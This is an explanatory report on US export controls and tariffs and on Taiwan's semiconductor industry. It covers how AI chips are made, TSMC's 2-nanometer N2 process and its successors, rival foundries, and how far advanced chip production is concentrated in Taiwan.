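# Export controls and US policy toward Taiwan's semiconductor industry, including TSMC's 2-nanometer chips

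## How AI chips are made, and why Taiwan is at the center

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims as its own. It makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced computer chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. One company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes nearly all of the leading processors for artificial intelligence (AI). The United States government uses export controls to decide who may receive those chips, chiefly to keep them out of China, and tariffs and investment deals to bring some of the production to the United States. Taiwan also restricts which chips and manufacturing processes may leave the island. Each of these policies applies to a particular step in making a chip.

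### From design to data center

Nvidia, the Californian company that leads the market for AI processors, owns no chip factories. Its engineers design processors such as the B300, using software that comes largely from two other US firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and Nvidia then pays other companies to build them. The industry calls companies like Nvidia "fabless" because they have no fabs, or chip factories. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), this avoids much of the cost and risk of owning manufacturing operations. Its US rivals work the same way. According to the research organization Epoch AI, AMD designs its own AI chips, Google develops its TPU chips with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chips with help from Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip.

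The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest. Nvidia also buys wafers from Samsung of South Korea, but the B300 and the rest of its Blackwell generation come from TSMC. Inside the fab, machines build the circuit in dozens of layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across. For each layer, they print a pattern with light, etch it into the surface and deposit new material. The wafer is then cut into dozens of rectangles called dies, which do the computing. Epoch AI estimates that this happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished processor ships.

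The machines that make the chips come from other countries. Printing the finest layers takes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). Tom's Hardware notes that ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of EUV machines. Heise online's *Lithography systems* gives the price of one as €170 million to €200 million, and about €350 million for the newest type. Much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers comes from Applied Materials and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. A foundry must buy from all three countries to make leading AI chips.

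A logic die also needs a lot of data delivered quickly. This comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die. Only three companies make HBM in quantity: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200.

Advanced packaging then joins the parts so closely that they work as one processor. TSMC's main version for AI chips, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the B300's two logic dies and its memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with shorter, denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. For other kinds of chip, designers often hire an outside company, known in the trade as an OSAT, to package and test the dies after the foundry makes them. Contract manufacturers then build the packaged processors into boards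 and servers. Nvidia names two Taiwanese ones, Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, and Fabrinet, whose main factories are in Thailand. The servers go to data centers, most often those of large US cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

The scarcest step in this chain has changed from year to year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each component Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon consumed. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output, and packaging held back production. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the constraint, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. Logic wafers were easier to get because the four needed only about 11 percent of leading-edge capacity, which also serves phones and personal computers, and could outbid other customers for more. Memory also made up about two-thirds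 of their component spending by the end of 2025, so by cost an AI processor is more a Korean product than a Taiwanese one. Taiwan is still central because memory buyers can choose among three suppliers, while buyers of the best logic dies and packaging have, in practice, only TSMC.

### What a process node is

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, named by a length such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometers. The length used to be a real measurement. In the 1970s and 1980s, as Moore recounts in *The Node Is Nonsense*, it described two roughly equal dimensions, the gate length (the gap that current crosses inside a transistor) and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Engineers made both about 30 percent smaller with each generation, so each transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and twice as many fitted on a chip.

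In the mid-1990s chipmakers began shrinking the gates faster than the wiring, so the "130-nanometer" node had 70-nanometer gates. Later they found ways to improve transistors without shrinking them much, but kept lowering the number in the node's name. When Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22-nanometer node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometers long and half the distance between wires was 40 nanometers. Mark Bohr, an Intel engineer, admitted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* that he could not point to any one dimension in the 32-nanometer node that measured 32 nanometers. At the 5-nanometer node, the closest gates are 48 nanometers apart.

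The "2" in N2, TSMC's newest process, is only a label, and it does not allow a fair comparison between companies because each picks its own numbers. Engineers have proposed better measures, including a three-part code for gate spacing, wire spacing and the number of transistor layers. None has replaced the old names, which are still useful because a foundry always knows which of its processes a wafer went through. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security preferred the node to a chip's claimed performance as a basis for control, since the foundry can verify the node at once.

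Each new node has also cost more than the last, and most companies have stopped developing new ones. GlobalFoundries, a US foundry, gave up on a 7-nanometer process in 2018. By 2020, Moore counted only Intel, Samsung and TSMC still pursuing the most advanced logic.

### How designers came to depend on TSMC

Few people in the industry would have put TSMC on that list when it opened in 1987. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before he moved to Taiwan to run the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government laboratory. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), he recalls that a minister, K.T. Li, gave him a few days to draw up a plan for a semiconductor company. The institute had licensed chip technology from the US company RCA in 1975, when the technology was already about a generation old, and by the time of Li's request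 it was two and a half generations behind the leaders. Taiwan was also weak in research, circuit design, sales and patents. Its one possible strength was manufacturing, so Chang proposed a company that would only manufacture chips.

Before TSMC, chip designers could hire only other chipmakers to manufacture their designs. Those chipmakers sold spare capacity as a sideline and, as the Chip History Center's *Morris Chang is the father of the semiconductor foundry industry* points out, competed with the customers they served. TSMC promised never to sell chips under its own name, but almost nobody needed the service. Philips of the Netherlands was the only large company willing to invest. According to TechInsights, Philips put up 27.5 percent of the first $48 million, a government fund supplied 48.3 percent, and Taiwanese companies supplied the rest under official pressure. For about four years,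 TSMC relied mainly on work that bigger chipmakers did not want.

At Texas Instruments, Chang noticed that many designers wanted to start their own firms but could not raise the money for a fab. A foundry removed that obstacle. The number of fabless companies grew from fewer than a hundred before 1991 to about a thousand by the time of the interview, and TSMC grew with them. Older companies were slower to switch to foundries. In Tech Design Forum's *The player*, Chang says Texas Instruments kept making its own chips for years and largely stopped once it could no longer price them competitively. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and companies headquartered in North America provided 75 percent of its revenue.

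President Donald Trump has repeatedly alleged that Taiwan "stole" the industry from the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). Chang, who is hardly a neutral witness, instead describes a paid license for aging technology, followed by a business that US chipmakers dismissed because they saw no market in it. Those chipmakers' successors later chose to become its customers.

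### Taiwan's political position

The government of the Republic of China, still Taiwan's official name, retreated to the island in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communist Party, which founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan but claims it, and its leader, Xi Jinping, refuses to rule out taking it by force. The United States recognized the government in Taipei as the government of all China until January 1, 1979, when it switched recognition to Beijing. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, and has had no formal diplomatic relations with the island since the switch. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides the legal basis for unofficial relations. Under the act, the United States makes defensive weapons available to Taiwan, but the text leaves open whether US forces would fight for it, a position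 known as strategic ambiguity. Trump added to the uncertainty in May 2026, when he held back a $14 billion arms package and called it "a very good negotiating chip" with China. Two offices take the place of embassies: the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a nonprofit corporation under contract to the State Department, and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington. They sign the agreements that governments would otherwise sign. Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, and Ingrid Larson, an AIT director, signed the February 2026 trade agreement, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan signs trade deal with U.S. to cut tariffs, open markets*.

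### Export controls, licenses and tariffs

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to particular countries, recipients or uses. Most controls require exporters to get a license before shipping rather than banning exports outright. The rules usually set out how officials will judge license applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Case-by-case review starts without that presumption. Switching between these standards can open or close a market even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

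The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civil and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations also cover many foreign-made chips whose production involved US technology, so they can apply to chips made in Taiwan.

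A tariff is a tax on imports, which the importer pays to customs at the border. Several US bodies share the power to impose one. Under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, the Commerce Department investigates whether certain imports threaten national security, and the president decides what to do about them. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act, the US Trade Representative investigates unfair foreign practices. Trump also used an emergency-powers law to set tariffs on Taiwan and most other trading partners, until the Supreme Court ruled against that use in February 2026.

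Taiwan divides the work in a similar way. The International Trade Administration, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, licenses exports of strategic goods. The Customs Administration, under the Ministry of Finance, collects tariffs, and the cabinet's Office of Trade Negotiations handles tariff talks with Washington. Since a 2022 amendment to the National Security Act, companies have also needed official approval to use certain critical technologies outside Taiwan. Taiwan has long debated how strict its controls should be. Chang said in 2007 that he would urge the government to match, but not exceed, US limits on technology for China.

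A single chip can be subject to both export controls and tariffs. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to sell small amounts of the H200 to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. Bringing them into the country for inspection triggers a 25 percent tariff. A chip made in Taiwan would therefore cross the Pacific twice before reaching a buyer in China. When Nvidia published its annual report, it had earned nothing under the license and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

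### Two aims that can collide

In its 2025 rule, BIS argues for keeping advanced chips from China because large AI models could help a military design weapons and make faster decisions. BIS says these models need great computing power, and that the chips that provide it are extremely hard to make without US tools. *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a January 2026 fact sheet from the Department of Commerce, argues for depending less on Taiwan. The US share of the world's wafer fabrication fell from 37 percent in 1990 to less than 10 percent in 2024. The department blames foreign industrial policy for the decline and considers it a danger to the economy and the armed forces.

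The two aims sometimes support each other. A fab in Arizona is subject to US law, which makes its output easier to control. Limits on memory sales to China took effect around the end of 2024, shutting out a large group of buyers just as US designers needed more high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Export controls can also conflict with US efforts to move chip production out of Taiwan. The controls work only if TSMC checks its customers and Taiwan's government cooperates, but US tariffs and demands for investment put pressure on both. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the United States and Taiwan to keep disagreeing over how much production can and should move. Controls also reduce sales that could help pay for new factories. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 when the US government began to require a license for its H20 chip, and Chinese customers still provided 9 percent of TSMC's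 revenue that year. The lost revenue is probably modest while demand elsewhere exceeds supply, but it would grow if the AI boom faded. The tariff on the H200 creates another conflict because the US Treasury collects money from sales that the controls are meant to limit.

New fabs take years to build, and until they are running, the United States needs Taiwan's fabs to keep working. The hardest conflict is that the more completely export controls cut China off from those fabs' best chips, the less China has to lose if production stops.

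## The 2-nanometer process and where it is produced

TSMC now makes Taiwan's most advanced chips with N2, its first process in the 2-nanometer class. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025, and a year later TSMC was still using it only in Taiwan, at Hsinchu in the north and Kaohsiung in the south. The process replaces a type of transistor that leading chipmakers had used for more than a decade, and its main benefit is that chips can do the same work with less electricity.

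### From fins to nanosheets

A transistor is a switch. Current flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A third terminal, the gate, is separated from the channel by a thin layer of insulator. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field that lets current through the channel. Without that voltage, the current should stop.

Some current always leaks, and the leak gets worse as transistors shrink. When the source and drain are very close together, the drain's electric field reaches into the channel and draws current through it even when the gate is off. The gate can prevent this only in the silicon near it. In older, flat transistors, the gate covered just the top of the channel. The FinFET, which Intel adopted in 2011, stands the channel on edge like a fin and wraps the gate over three sides. TSMC used this design down to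 its 3-nanometer processes. But the foot of the fin joins the silicon underneath, where the gate's control is weakest, and with a very short gate some current leaks there. A thinner fin would bring all the silicon closer to the gate, but it would carry less current and be harder to make evenly across a wafer.

Leakage raises power use in two ways. Billions of transistors draw current even when idle. A gate with weak control also needs a larger voltage to take the transistor from fully off to fully on, which raises the power used for switching. Switching power is roughly P = CV²f, where C is the circuit's capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often the transistors switch. Because the voltage is squared, lowering it by 15 percent saves about 28 percent of the switching power (0.85² ≈ 0.72).

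N2 lays the channel flat again but divides it into several thin, stacked sheets, with the gate around all four sides of each. Engineers call this a gate-all-around or nanosheet transistor. To build one, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium and fills the gaps with insulator and gate material. No part of the channel is far from the gate, and the stack carries more current than a single sheet of the same width. Designers can also make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, whereas a FinFET's strength goes up in steps because it has a whole number of fins. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024), most of N2's gains come from the new transistors and from NanoFlex, a TSMC method for combining fast circuit blocks with compact, low-power ones.

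### What extreme ultraviolet light does

A lithography machine shines light on a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a smaller image of it onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest detail it can print is approximately

R = k × λ / NA

where R is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The previous generation of machines uses light of 193 nanometers and an NA of 1.35, so λ/NA is 143 nanometers. For standard EUV machines, with light of 13.5 nanometers and an NA of 0.33, it is 41. At a typical k of 0.3, the older machines can print lines about 43 nanometers wide and EUV machines lines about 12 nanometers wide.

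Chipmakers can print features smaller than the older machines' limit by splitting one layer's pattern among several masks and printing them in turn. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. TSMC says EUV reduces the number of masks and gives better control over variation between chips. It first used EUV in volume before N2, for N7+, a version of its 7-nanometer process. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines and still depend on repeated exposures with the older machines.

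The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, raise the NA to 0.55 and can print lines about 40 percent finer. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that the company would start using them in production in 2030, once they were mature and cheap enough, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a transcript of the call. On that schedule, N2 and every successor TSMC has announced through 2029 will use standard EUV machines. Wei rejected the idea that adopting High-NA later than competitors would put TSMC at a disadvantage.

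### Speed, power and density

TSMC compares N2 with N3E, the improved version of its 3-nanometer process. The table gives TSMC's own figures for N2 and three later processes. The N2 figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*, and the A14 figures come from TSMC's July 2026 earnings call.

| Process | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Chip density | Volume production |
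|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | 15% higher | Began in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | 18% higher | 36% lower | 15% higher | Planned for the second half of 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% higher | 15–20% lower | Up to 10% higher | Expected in 2027 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% higher | 25–30% lower | Almost 20% higher | Planned for 2028 |

A designer can take the full speed gain, the full power reduction or some of each, but not both in full.

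Density has improved least. N2 fits only 15 percent more transistors into the same area, whereas early nodes doubled the number. AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node* explains that TSMC's measure assumes a chip that is half logic, 30 percent SRAM (the fast memory built into a processor) and 20 percent analog circuits, and that SRAM and analog circuits now barely shrink. For logic alone, the gain is up to 20 percent.

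Customers also pay more for each wafer. In *TSMC to raise prices by up to 10% in 2026* (2025), Thubron put the reported price of an N2 wafer at about $30,000, compared with $20,000 to $25,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer. If those prices are right, an N2 wafer costs 20 to 50 percent more but holds only 15 percent more circuitry, so each transistor costs roughly 4 to 30 percent more. For most of the industry's history, new nodes made transistors cheaper, but the main benefit customers get from N2 is lower power use.

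N2's power saving is worth a lot to a data center owner who cannot get more electricity. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts and each AI processor accounts for 1,000 watts, so the site can run 100,000 processors. If N2 cut the whole 1,000 watts by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed, the site could run 133,000 to 143,000. The real gain would be smaller because the new process affects only the logic dies. If these use 600 of the 1,000 watts, and memory, networking and cooling use the other 400, the total per processor falls to between 820 and 850 watts. The site could then run about 118,000 to 122,000 processors, which is 18 to 22 percent more computing from the same supply. The owner would have to buy the extra processors, so the saving matters most where electricity limits computing more than money does.

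### N2P and A16

N2P is a refinement of N2 that runs about 5 percent faster. It follows the same design rules, which are the geometric limits on a chip's layout, so customers can move to it without redesigning their chips from scratch. TSMC expects N2P to account for most 2-nanometer use. TrendForce (2025) reported in October that TSMC planned to begin mass production of N2P in the second half of 2026. TSMC's quarterly results give one revenue figure for all 2-nanometer wafers, so they do not show how much, if any, comes from N2P.

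A16 keeps the nanosheets and changes the wiring. In an ordinary chip, all the wires lie above the transistors, where the thick ones that deliver power take up space needed for the thin ones that carry signals. Voltage also drops as power passes down through the layers of wiring. A16 moves the power wires to the back of the wafer, beneath the transistors, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front and shortens the power's path. TSMC calls its version of this design Super Power Rail. According to AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026*, it connects directly to the source and drain of each transistor, which saves the most space but is also the most complex and expensive approach.

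Large AI dies gain the most from backside power because they draw a lot of power and have dense wiring. Phones need it less. According to *台積魏哲家：A14客戶參與比2奈米更活躍*, a report on the October call by the Taiwanese news outlet 聯合新聞網, Wei named the iPhone as a product that does not use backside power and said that some AI accelerators might. A16 is therefore an exception to the usual pattern of phones adopting a new process first.

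Sources differ on when A16 will enter volume production. TSMC originally scheduled it for the second half of 2026, and Wccftech's *TSMC A16 node promises speed boost, power cut over 2nm* gives the fourth quarter. But in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*, TSMC executive Kevin Zhang says the process will be ready in 2026, while volume production depends on customers and should begin in 2027. If the power savings of N2P and A16 simply multiplied, an A16 chip would need a little over half the power of an N3E chip at the same speed (0.64 × 0.80 to 0.85 ≈ 0.51 to 0.54). A16 may matter more than N2 for AI data centers.

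### Output, revenue and yield in late 2026

TSMC usually starts a new process in one or two buildings, but it planned to have five producing N2 within the first year. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) lists them as the first two phases of Fab 20 in Hsinchu, beside the company's main research center, and the first three phases of Fab 22 in Kaohsiung. (A phase is in effect a separate factory on a shared site.) An earthquake or power failure at one site would leave the other running, but a blockade of the island would affect both. TSMC is building more N2 fabs in Arizona, but they won't start production until later in the decade.

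TSMC does not give a monthly wafer count for N2, so the available figures are estimates. Tom's Hardware based its estimate on TSMC's statement that first-year N2 capacity would be 45 percent above that of its first 3-nanometer process. Earlier reports put the capacity of that process at about 60,000 wafers a month, which suggests about 90,000 for N2 at the end of 2026. Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026), citing the Taiwanese news group UDN, reported in September that TSMC had raised its year-end target from 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month. Even 120,000 would be less than a tenth of TSMC's total capacity, which exceeded 17 million wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month.

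Comptoir Hardware puts N2 output, as distinct from capacity, at about 20,000 wafers a month at the end of July. DonanımHaber's *TSMC 2nm üretiminde eşiği geçti* (2026), which relies on a newspaper from the same Taiwanese group, attributes the 20,000 to Fab 20 alone.

Revenue can be used to roughly check the production estimates. TSMC reported that 2-nanometer chips brought in 3 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third, when 3-nanometer chips brought in 33 percent. Total revenue in the third quarter was $46.7 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, and wafers made up about 84 percent of total revenue in 2025. If that share still held, 2-nanometer wafers brought in about $3.1 billion. At $30,000 a wafer, this is about 105,000 wafers, or 35,000 a month, up from roughly 11,000 a month in the second quarter.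 These wafers entered the fabs months before TSMC sold them, so production was probably higher by autumn. This estimate fits DonanımHaber's reading better than a company-wide total of 20,000 in July, and it shows that reaching 120,000 by December would take a large increase.

TSMC expects its capacity for the N2 family in 2027 to be more than twice that of 2026, partly because the fabs that started up during 2026 will run for the full year. For now, the new process is lowering profits slightly, as new processes usually do while their expensive machines run below capacity. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, forecast that N2 would reduce the gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year. Strong demand made up for much of this, and the margin was still 66.4 percent in the third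 quarter.

Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, is harder to judge. TSMC called N2's yield "good" in October without giving a percentage, and has said that it is improving faster than 3-nanometer yields did at the same stage. 3DTested's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* (2025) reported an average yield above 90 percent on 256-megabit SRAM test blocks. At N2's density of about 38 megabits of SRAM per square millimeter, such a block covers only about 7 square millimeters. A phone processor covers about 100 and the largest AI dies about 800, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

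Larger dies have lower yields. If defects fall at random, the yield is approximately e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At an illustrative rate (not TSMC's) of one fatal defect per 10 square centimeters, a phone processor of 1 square centimeter would yield about 90 percent, but an AI die of 8 square centimeters only about 45 percent. In practice, designers save some damaged AI dies by switching off the faulty parts.

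### Which chips use N2

This arithmetic is one reason new processes usually go to phones first. Phone makers also buy in large volumes and release new models every year. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Uncorks A16 With Super Power Rail* notes that premium phones have led adoption of most nodes.

N2 has only partly followed the pattern. Comptoir Hardware lists MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 Pro phone processor and AMD's EPYC Venice server CPU as products that use it. DonanımHaber expected two other phone processors, Apple's A20 Pro and Google's Tensor G6, to be among the first. UDN reported that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and MediaTek all increased their N2 bookings by 10 to 20 percent during 2026. Customers had also completed four times as many N2 designs as they had 3-nanometer designs at the same stage.

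AMD's MI455X is the clearest example of a 2-nanometer AI accelerator, the type of processor that does most of the computation in training and running AI models. AMD has confirmed that the chip uses TSMC's 2-nanometer process, although some of its dies are made on a 3-nanometer process. Most competing chips use older processes. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, including the B300, uses a version of TSMC's 4-nanometer process, as did the earlier H200. Nvidia designed its next generation, Rubin, for a 3-nanometer process, although DonanımHaber had expected it to use the 2-nanometer process. Amazon's Trainium3 is also a 3-nanometer chip.

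AI companies therefore do not yet depend heavily on N2. If only the N2 lines stopped, phone makers and AMD would suffer first, and most AI processors would still be made on the 3- and 4-nanometer lines. TSMC is adding capacity on those lines too, and now plans two more 3-nanometer fabs in Tainan after Wei said demand had exceeded its earlier plans. AI processor production will shift toward the 2-nanometer family as designers start to use A16.

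### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Three other companies have 2-nanometer-class processes in production or development, and all three use gate-all-around transistors. Samsung began making these transistors at its 3-nanometer node in 2022, about three years before TSMC did at N2, but struggled with yields and won few large customers. The first major product of Samsung's 2-nanometer process was its own phone processor, the Exynos 2600. The most important outside order came in July 2025, when Tesla agreed to a $16.5 billion contract for chips from a new Samsung fab in Taylor, Texas. Unconfirmed press reports in late 2025 put the yield of Samsung's 2-nanometer process at 50 to 60 percent. Estimates of its output are hard to compare with TSMC's because Samsung defines high-volume production differently, as a contributor to the industry forum SemiWiki points out.

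Intel's 18A process entered volume production at about the same time as N2 and already combines nanosheets with backside power, which TSMC will not offer until A16. Intel's backside wiring, PowerVia, attaches to the contact above the transistor rather than directly to its source and drain. Tom's Hardware puts the full capacity of Intel's main 18A fab, in Arizona, at about 40,000 wafers a month, less than half of the lowest year-end estimate for N2. Intel's foundry division mainly serves Intel itself, which uses 18A for its Panther Lake laptop processors. Outside customers provided only $307 million of the division's $17.8 billion in revenue in 2025, and most of them were buying packaging. In October 2025, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said 18A yields were adequate to supply products but too low for the profit margins Intel wanted.

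Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government support, is developing a 2-nanometer process with technology from IBM. It made its first working nanosheet transistors in 2025 at a plant in Hokkaido and aims for volume production in 2027, so it has no commercial output or production yield to compare. Fabs normally process wafers in batches of 25 at some steps, but Rapidus plans to process every wafer individually. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, believes this will deliver chips sooner, though it uses the machines less efficiently.

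The four companies do not publish enough to rank their technology exactly. SemiWiki's review of TSMC's 2024 conference paper on N2 found that the paper lacked the usual detail. TSMC's commercial lead is clearer. The SemiWiki contributor puts its share of completed 2-nanometer-class designs at more than 90 percent, a forum estimate that is consistent with the order books. Samsung had the new transistor years earlier and Intel had backside power first, but neither lead drew many customers away from TSMC.

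This may change while N2 is in short supply. On the July call, an analyst noted that several US companies were already in talks with TSMC's competitors. Wei replied that changing foundries takes about five years, because a customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, adapt its design and wait for capacity. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but each foundry does have its own design rules, and a chip laid out for N2 cannot go into production at Samsung or Intel without a substantial redesign.

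## How concentrated production is, and what an interruption would cost

Customers need years to change foundries, so they could not switch in a crisis. The damage from a stoppage in Taiwan would therefore depend on how much of the world's supply comes from there and how long the interruption lasted. Taiwan makes roughly 90 percent of the world's AI processors. Politicians and journalists often cite the same share for all advanced chips, but that figure is out of date.

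### Where "90 percent" comes from

In 2019, Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity to make logic chips on processes below 10 nanometers, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. These figures come from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association that used a database of the world's fabs kept by the trade association SEMI.

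This narrow category excluded memory and accounted for only 2 percent of the world's wafer capacity at the time. Taiwan had 20 percent of capacity for all kinds of chips. The 10-nanometer cut-off also excluded Intel, whose newest process in 2019 was called "10-nanometer" even though it packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's 7-nanometer process. In the next category, from 10 to 22 nanometers, the United States had 43 percent of capacity and Taiwan 28 percent.

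Later writers dropped these details. Jones and Krulikowski (2024), in *Taiwan—The Silicon Island*, a staff briefing from the US International Trade Commission, applied the 92 percent to 2021 and to "the most advanced chips". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington research group, still used the figure in the present tense in a 2025 commentary (ITIF). By March 2026, Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026) attributed 90 percent of advanced semiconductor production to TSMC alone, replacing Taiwan's share of capacity with one company's share of output.

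Newer estimates of Taiwan's share range from half to four-fifths. The figure for 2022 comes from the original study's successor, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), as reported by a Korean newspaper and relayed by TrendForce. TrendForce's own figures for 2023 appear in iConnect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. The Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking* (2025) uses the SEMI database again. The most recent figure comes from Bloomberg Economics' February 2026 analysis of a Taiwan crisis, republished by Insurance Journal (2026).

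| Processes counted | Date | Taiwan's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic below 10 nm | 2019 | 92% | BCG and Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Below 10 nm | 2022 | 69% | TrendForce |
| 16/14 nm and below | 2023 | 68% | iConnect007 |
| 7 nm and below | 2023 | Nearly 80% | iConnect007 |
| 5 nm and below | Third quarter of 2023 | 52% | Federal Reserve |
| Most advanced logic | 2024 | 62% | Insurance Journal |

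Much of the spread between these estimates depends on which companies they include. TrendForce counts foundries, while the SEMI database also includes companies that make their own chips. Intel's fabs probably explain most of the 15 percent that the Federal Reserve economists found in the United States. TrendForce's figure is more relevant to a designer such as Nvidia, which has to hire a foundry. The year also matters, because South Korea's share of capacity below 10 nanometers rose from 8 to 31 percent between 2019 and 2022.

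Capacity estimates for late 2026 put TSMC's N2 at 90,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, all in Taiwan, and Intel's main 18A fab at 40,000 when it is fully equipped. Taiwan would then have roughly 69 to 75 percent of 2-nanometer-class capacity, or somewhat less with Samsung included. TrendForce expects Taiwan to have about 55 percent of advanced capacity by 2030 and the United States about 28 percent, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025).

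### Revenue, AI processors and packaging

TSMC's share of foundry revenue, often cited in the same arguments, measures the company's sales rather than Taiwan's output. TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4 percent. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 73 percent, up from 65 percent two years earlier. TSMC and three smaller Taiwanese foundries in the top ten together account for about 78 percent.

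These shares include older chips and the output of TSMC's fabs abroad, and they rise when TSMC raises its prices. They exclude the chips that Intel makes for itself. The research firm IDC uses a wider definition of the industry that includes companies like Intel, and on that basis Zeng (2026) expects TSMC to have 44 percent of the market in 2026. Under the narrower definition, TSMC's share for the same year is 73 percent.

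Production of AI processors is much more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. An annual AI survey summarized in the Taipei Times (2026) reached the same conclusion about TSMC. In that survey, Nvidia accounted for 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, followed by Google and Amazon, and all three rely on TSMC. Huawei, whose processors come from Chinese fabs, had a small share. Neither source gives an exact percentage for Taiwan, but "90 percent" is far more accurate for AI processors than for advanced chips as a whole.

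Taiwan is harder to replace in advanced packaging than in ordinary packaging. Mainland China and Taiwan together had more than 60 percent of the world's packaging and testing capacity in 2021, and the Semiconductor Industry Association expects them to keep the largest share. Much of this is ordinary work that companies in Malaysia or elsewhere can also do. But Epoch AI describes capacity for CoWoS, the advanced packaging used in AI processors, as essentially under TSMC's control. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month.

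### Why production concentrates

A modern fab is so expensive that only a company with enormous sales can pay for one. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that an advanced logic fab cost $30 billion to $40 billion to build and run for ten years. The owner pays most of that whether or not the fab is busy. Suppose a fab costs $35 billion over ten years, two-thirds of it fixed, and can process 30,000 wafers a month. Each wafer then costs about $9,700 at full capacity and about $16,200 at half capacity. A foundry can fill its lines with orders from hundreds of customers, while a company that makes only its own chips depends on demand for its own products.

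Higher volume also helps a chipmaker improve its yields. Engineers do this by tracing defects on finished wafers back to the step that caused them, so the company that processes the most wafers tends to find the causes first. Better yields lower the cost of each working chip and bring in more orders, which give engineers more wafers to learn from. A newcomer has to buy the same machines while its yields are still poor.

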